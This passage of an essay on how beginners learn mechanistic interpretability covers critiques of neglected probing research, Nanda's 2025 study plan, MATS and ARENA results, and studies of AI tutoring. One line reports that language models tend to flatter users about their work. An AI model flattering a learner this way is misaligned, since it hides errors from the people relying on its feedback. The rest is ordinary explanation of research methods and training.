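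Researchers kept publishing on probes without discussing the earlier work. Casper's example is a 2022 paper by Burns and colleagues, who trained a probe to separate true from false statements without labelled answers and called the method "contrast-consistent search". Casper thought "contrastive probing" would have been a clearer name, and complained that the paper did not cite the probing literature, which already included probes trained without labels. In 2023 Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, said another paper had ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. The same year, Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". If these criticisms are right, the papers repeated old work and used weak comparisons, but their main results could still be correct.

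### Publishing a result and learning a skill

Almost all of these complaints are about papers and posts by established researchers, including Olah, the developers of causal scrubbing and Burns's group. Casper reports that juniors hear bad advice and that researchers overlook relevant work, but he gives no example of someone who followed the advice and then overlooked relevant work. His examples are good evidence that authors should search widely before calling something new, but they provide little evidence about whether a beginner who reads for three months learns faster than one who starts with experiments.

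Probes need a baseline from the first experiment. But a tutorial can explain a control task in a page, and a learner who has already compared an exact repetition with a shuffled one will recognise the idea. Learners can read that page when they need it, without first reading everything on probes since 2016.

Casper also criticised the toy problems that many beginners practise on. He argued that explaining a network requires someone to find a program that matches what it does, and that this resembles program synthesis, the automatic writing of programs, which computer scientists already know is very hard at scale. A person can easily write the program for a toy problem by hand, so success there shows little about large models. One commenter thought the comparison possible but far from obvious, and "reinventing" much too strong a word for it. The commenter also said that toy problems in science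 have often led to theories that help with real problems. Casper agreed, but said that toy work should lead to competitive engineering at some point, and that he saw no clear trend towards this after about six years of research on circuits. Whoever is right, a toy problem can still teach someone how to run a controlled experiment.

Beginners have a better reason to read a little of the older literature early. A researcher can look for earlier work just before publishing, but only if they know what to search for. Someone who has learned the word "superposition" may not think to search for "entanglement" or "distributed coding", and someone who knows "activation patching" may miss "causal mediation analysis". Reading a broad survey for an afternoon would teach a beginner most of these terms and make the checks on prior work that Nanda recommends in his 2025 advice more likely to succeed.

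### How far the divide has narrowed

By 2025 some of the critics and the people they criticised were writing together. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) was co-written by Nanda, Casper and Geiger, whose work the commenter had accused AI safety researchers of neglecting. In *Unboxing the Black Box*, Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025) conclude that the clash led to a productive dialogue and that both communities began to combine their methods. They offer little direct evidence for this, but they note that researchers now often classify probing as a mechanistic method.

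The surveys of 2026 provide better evidence. *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2026), published in *Computational Linguistics*, organises its survey of mechanistic interpretability around causal mediation analysis, the framework that Vig and colleagues used in 2020. Belinkov co-wrote both papers. Barez and colleagues, including Saphra, traced the field's history back well before 2020 and wrote that scattered communities had increasingly converged under the name "mechanistic interpretability". Their first standard for probing research is to report control-task baselines. They also released notebooks that reproduce key findings, so a beginner can now learn some of the older literature by running code.

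The two communities still haven't fully merged. Mueller and colleagues find "little unity in the field", because most studies use their own improvised evaluations and share no theoretical foundation. Researchers also still disagree about the field's boundaries. Barez and colleagues, for example, don't count probing on its own as mechanistic interpretability. A commenter on Sharkey's *Mech interp is not pre-paradigmatic* (2025) asked why the field's researchers still mostly ignored work by people who didn't use the label.

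## 2025 to 2026: a month of basics, then short projects

Most of this criticism was already public when Nanda published a new guide, *How To Become A Mechanistic Interpretability Researcher*, in September 2025. By then he was running DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team and had mentored about 50 junior researchers. He still wanted beginners to start experimenting early, but he now put a time limit on each stage. He advised spending at most a month on the basics, then two to four weeks on throwaway research mini-projects of one to five days each. After that, learners would work in sprints of one to two weeks and drop each project at the end of its sprint unless it was going very well.

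A month here means about 200 working hours, or about 20 weeks for someone with ten free hours a week. In that time the learner writes a simple transformer from scratch, gets used to one interpretability library, and tries four techniques on a small model. These are activation patching, linear probing, using a sparse autoencoder, and collecting the texts that activate some component most strongly. A sparse autoencoder is an extra network that splits activations into many parts, ideally with one concept to each part. Learners may look up as much of the code as they like, as long as they can explain each technique correctly to a friend or a chatbot.

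One exercise from this stage is to make GPT-2 Small sound happier. The learner has a language model write 32 happy prompts and 32 sad ones, runs GPT-2 on all of them, and records the activations at a middle layer. The difference between the two averages is a *steering vector*:

steering vector = average activation on happy prompts − average activation on sad prompts

The learner adds a multiple of this vector to GPT-2's activations while it generates text, then asks another model to rate how happy the text sounds. The results depend heavily on the multiple, so Nanda tells people to try several. The exercise also needs a control, such as a random vector of the same length. Nanda mentions RMU, a method for making models forget knowledge, whose developers thought it relied on a meaningful steering vector. Later researchers found that a random vector worked just as well, because any large enough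 vector broke the model.

### Fast feedback first

Nanda orders research skills by how soon a learner can find out whether they did something well.

| Feedback takes | Skills |
|---|---|
| Minutes to hours | Writing, running and debugging experiments; interpreting one result |
| Days | Understanding the concepts; exploring without getting stuck; writing up results |
| Weeks | Choosing the next experiment; knowing when to drop a project; recognising a bad idea in advance |
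| Months | Coming up with good research ideas |

Nanda tells beginners to start with the skills that give quick feedback, such as running experiments, because someone who runs ten in a day has ten chances to correct a mistake. It may take months to learn that a research idea has failed, so he tells beginners to "cheat" on that slower skill by extending a published paper or taking an idea from a mentor.

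The weakness of this argument is that quick feedback can be poor. A plot appears within minutes, but it may not show that the experiment lacked a control. Nanda accepts that people take longer to learn to spot subtle bugs and misleading results than to learn to run code. In place of a teacher, he suggests spending five minutes listing ways a hypothesis could be false, and at least an hour reviewing each finished project. He also suggests asking a language model to attack the argument, though he thinks this probably won't work.

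One of his starter projects is to take the probes from *Geometry of Truth*, a paper on how language models represent true and false statements, replicate them on a newer model, and then try to break them. A learner could train a linear probe on statements such as "Paris is in France" and "Paris is in Japan", then test it on the same statements with "not" added. If the probe has only learned which cities and countries go together, it will classify "Paris is not in France" as true, and its accuracy on these statements will fall far below the 50 percent expected from guessing. This is a good first project because the learner can finish it in a few days and will learn as much if the probe fails as if it works.

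Nanda's rule for mini-projects is to try another approach after two hours without learning anything. After two or three dead ends, the learner can pick another problem. In the later sprints, he treats five hours without learning anything as a reason to change approach, and two days as a reason to consider dropping the project. Stopping by default makes sense when the first projects are probably badly chosen and people grow attached to them. But a learner who applied the rule too eagerly would never practise getting unstuck, and Nanda warns about this too.

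This order postpones learning to find and scope one's own problem, a skill Rachel Thomas realized she lacked after her doctorate. Nanda leaves that to the sprints, where learners write down at least 20 ideas in an hour, score them, and compare their scores with a mentor's if they have one. The comparison is a clever way to get feedback in an afternoon that would normally take months, but a person working alone can't do it.

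### What changed after 2022

Nanda no longer recommends research on toy models trained on algorithmic tasks, although some of his best-known work was of this kind. He found that a small network trained on modular addition (adding numbers that wrap around, like hours on a clock) had learned an algorithm based on Fourier transforms. He now thinks researchers have established that such networks are sometimes interpretable, and he doubts that more detailed findings about them will apply to real language models. He is also less interested in papers that only identify a circuit or slightly improve sparse autoencoders. People could still use a toy model for practice, since he tells them to ignore fads during mini-projects.

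These changes stem from a loss of faith in completely reverse-engineering a model. Nanda told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours that he had gone from seeing a low chance that interpretability would be "an incredibly big deal" to a high chance that it would be a "medium big deal". In December 2025, he, Lewis Smith and other members of the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved to working directly on safety problems. Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so researchers need to look at activations to catch problems.

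A beginner in late 2026 is therefore preparing for somewhat different work than a beginner in 2022 was, and part of the 2025 guide is already dated. Nanda's latest LessWrong posts, from October 2026, were about research and hiring rather than getting started. One introduced a benchmark of 3,356 questions for tools that translate activations into text.

TransformerLens can now load more than 9,000 models, but its maintainers plan to remove the old way of loading them in the next major version, according to TransformerLens' *Model Tables*. Many existing tutorials use the old way, so anyone following one of them after the removal will have to install a 3.x version or convert the code.

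### When to read

In the new guide, Nanda partly accommodates the critics. He still calls it a mistake to spend months reading papers before writing code. In the first month, he wants learners to skim widely and read at least one paper in full, working out what problem it addresses and how it relates to other research. They can ignore novelty in mini-projects, but he expects them to check for earlier work once they start serious projects. He still welcomes deliberate replication, though he says AI literature searches leave learners much less excuse for repeating earlier work by accident.

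This fits the critics' examples, which were nearly all published papers and posts. Nanda also gives the older field more credit than he used to. He told 80,000 Hours that probes "significantly predate mech interp", and his list of good academic labs includes those of Belinkov, Andreas and Wiegreffe, who had all complained or joked about newcomers ignoring earlier research.

AI search also helps learners who don't know the field's vocabulary. Someone who has never heard of causal mediation analysis can describe the experiment in ordinary words and ask whether anyone has done it. They still have to judge whether the papers it finds contain the same idea, which usually means reading them. Nanda admits that he often doesn't check a model's summary against the paper because the best models are pretty good. Skipping that check is riskier for a beginner, who is less likely to notice when a summary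 is wrong.

The guide does less to prevent mistakes that people make with a method from the start, such as using probes without a baseline. Nanda tells learners to compare their results with plausible alternatives, but few people would think to try Hewitt and Liang's random labels without being told.

### Results from MATS and ARENA

Nanda's own stream in the MATS fellowship comes closest to a trial of his method. Applicants spend about 12 hours, and at most 20, on an interpretability problem of their choice and send him a write-up. About 32 enter a five-week online phase, where they study and do mini-projects part-time for three weeks, then work in pairs on a two-week sprint. He then takes about eight into a 12-week programme, in which each pair writes a paper and meets him for an hour and a half a week. *Neel Nanda's MATS Summer 2026 Applications Open!* (Ha, 2025) gives the same group sizes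 for the summer 2026 round.

According to Nanda, everyone who recently reached the final phase published a paper at a top machine-learning conference as joint first author. Five of the eight people in one cohort started with minimal interpretability experience. So, at least under these conditions, a person can go from little background to a published paper within months.

It is much harder to say that early projects were the cause. Nanda selects people through a small research project, then selects again largely on how well they do in a longer one, so the final eight have already shown twice that they are good at research. He also provides much of what beginners lack by helping them choose a problem, pointing out earlier work and telling them when to give up. Nobody assigned similar applicants to spend three months reading with the same mentor instead. Following the applicants who narrowly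 missed the cut would help separate the effects of selection from those of training, but not the effects of the projects from those of the mentoring.

The wider MATS figures have the same problem. MATS (2026) reports that about 80 percent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security. But its summer 2026 fellows received a research manager, housing, a $15,000 stipend and $12,000 for computing, and about 2,200 people had applied for roughly 120 places. In a 2025 alumni survey analysed by MATS, 32 people credited the programme with improving their research or technical skill, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. MATS warns that successful people tend to be the ones who answer such surveys. Its written conclusions also place connections and credentials above skill, which doesn't match its counts.

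ARENA is a five-week course in London founded by Callum McDougall, whose tutorials Nanda recommends. It publishes more detail about what participants learn. For the round in May and June 2026, 571 people applied and 26 finished. On average, they rated their skill in mechanistic interpretability at 3.7 out of 10 before the course and 6.4 after it. Their confidence that they could build a one-layer transformer rose from 6.6 to 9.2. These are self-ratings, and some participants reported getting through only about half of the interpretability material.

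Participants guessed that they would have needed 2.4 weeks to learn the one week of material on transformers and interpretability on their own. The two previous cohorts had guessed 3.2 and 3.5 weeks. The drop might be due to better AI tutors or a more academic cohort, since twelve of the 26 participants had or were pursuing doctorates. Six had full-time jobs in AI safety lined up by the end, but all six had their offers before the course began. Average enjoyment was 8.8 out of 10, down from 9.7 in the ARENA round at the start of the year, though enjoyment is a poor guide to how much people learn.

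One participant thought that the course hadn't taught the material much faster than self-study would have, and that its main benefit was the structure and motivation "for it to actually happen". This may be the most useful evidence for someone studying alone. Nanda's deadlines provide some structure, but there are no good figures on how many people who start his guide alone finish a mini-project.

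### Learning with AI tools

Nanda recommends using language models for both learning and research, but in different ways. He suggests that learners use them as tutors. They can ask for exercises, or summarise a paper in their own words and ask what they got wrong. Since models tend to flatter, he suggests pretending that someone else wrote the summary. For coding tutorials such as ARENA's, he allows only a chatbot in the browser, with no copying and pasting of its code. For research, he thinks it is a mistake not to rely heavily on AI for coding.

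*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) tested something close to the first situation. The study recruited 52 people who used Python at least weekly but had never used Trio, a library for running several operations at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years, so they resembled the many newcomers to interpretability who can already program. Everyone had up to 35 minutes for two tasks, with starter code and brief explanations. A randomly chosen half could also use a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and write the full solution on request. Afterwards everyone took a quiz without AI.

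The group with AI averaged 50 percent on the quiz and the group without it averaged 67 percent, according to Anthropic, where Tamkin works (d = 0.74, p = 0.01). The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points, not 17. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, but that difference could be due to chance. The gap in scores was largest on debugging questions. Shen and Tamkin think this is because people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them themselves.

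They also watched screen recordings and sorted the AI users by how they worked:

| Use of the assistant | People | Quiz score (%) | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had it write all the code | 4 | 39 | 19.5 |
| Asked questions at first, then handed over the coding | 4 | 35 | 22 |
| Repeatedly had it debug or check code | 4 | 24 | 31 |
| Asked only conceptual questions | 7 | 65 | 22 |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68 | 24 |
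| Had it write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86 | 24 |

The people who asked only conceptual questions scored about as well as those who had no AI, which fits Nanda's advice to treat AI as a tutor. The two highest scorers broke his rule against pasting code but questioned the assistant about the code afterwards. Two people are too few to show that the rule is wrong, and all these comparisons are weak because the participants chose how to use the assistant. Those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.

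The main comparison is stronger because Shen and Tamkin assigned the groups at random, but it covers at most 35 minutes of work and a quiz straight afterwards. They also told people to work as fast as possible, which probably encouraged shortcuts. GPT-4o was already old when Nanda wrote the 2025 guide, in which he told learners not to use it. A better model might explain things more clearly, but would also make it easier to hand over the whole task. Shen and Tamkin expect coding agents to harm learning more than a chatbot does, because the user needs to think less about what to ask, though they didn't test this.

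Other research suggests the same. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solved logic puzzles alone, then with AI available on request, then alone again. Those who had asked for help did worse in the final phase, though this may be because struggling solvers asked more often. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) tracked 10,419 users of Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Users with stronger signs of AI use tended to improve more slowly, except among those linked to the rosters of two elite competitions. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) cites repeated experiments in which AI raised performance on the task at hand, but later performance without AI stayed flat or fell. The results varied a lot depending on how the interaction was designed.

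None of these studies measured whether people got better at research. An interpretability researcher in 2026 may never need to write a patching experiment without help, and lessons on working with coding agents were among the most frequent requests for new ARENA material. But researchers still need to notice when an experiment is wrong, even when the mistake causes no error message, like the miscounted offset in the induction-head exercise. Of the skills Shen and Tamkin measured, debugging is the closest to this, and it is where the AI users fell furthest behind. If AI wrote most of the code for an important result, Nanda recommends writing the experiment again by hand before publishing.
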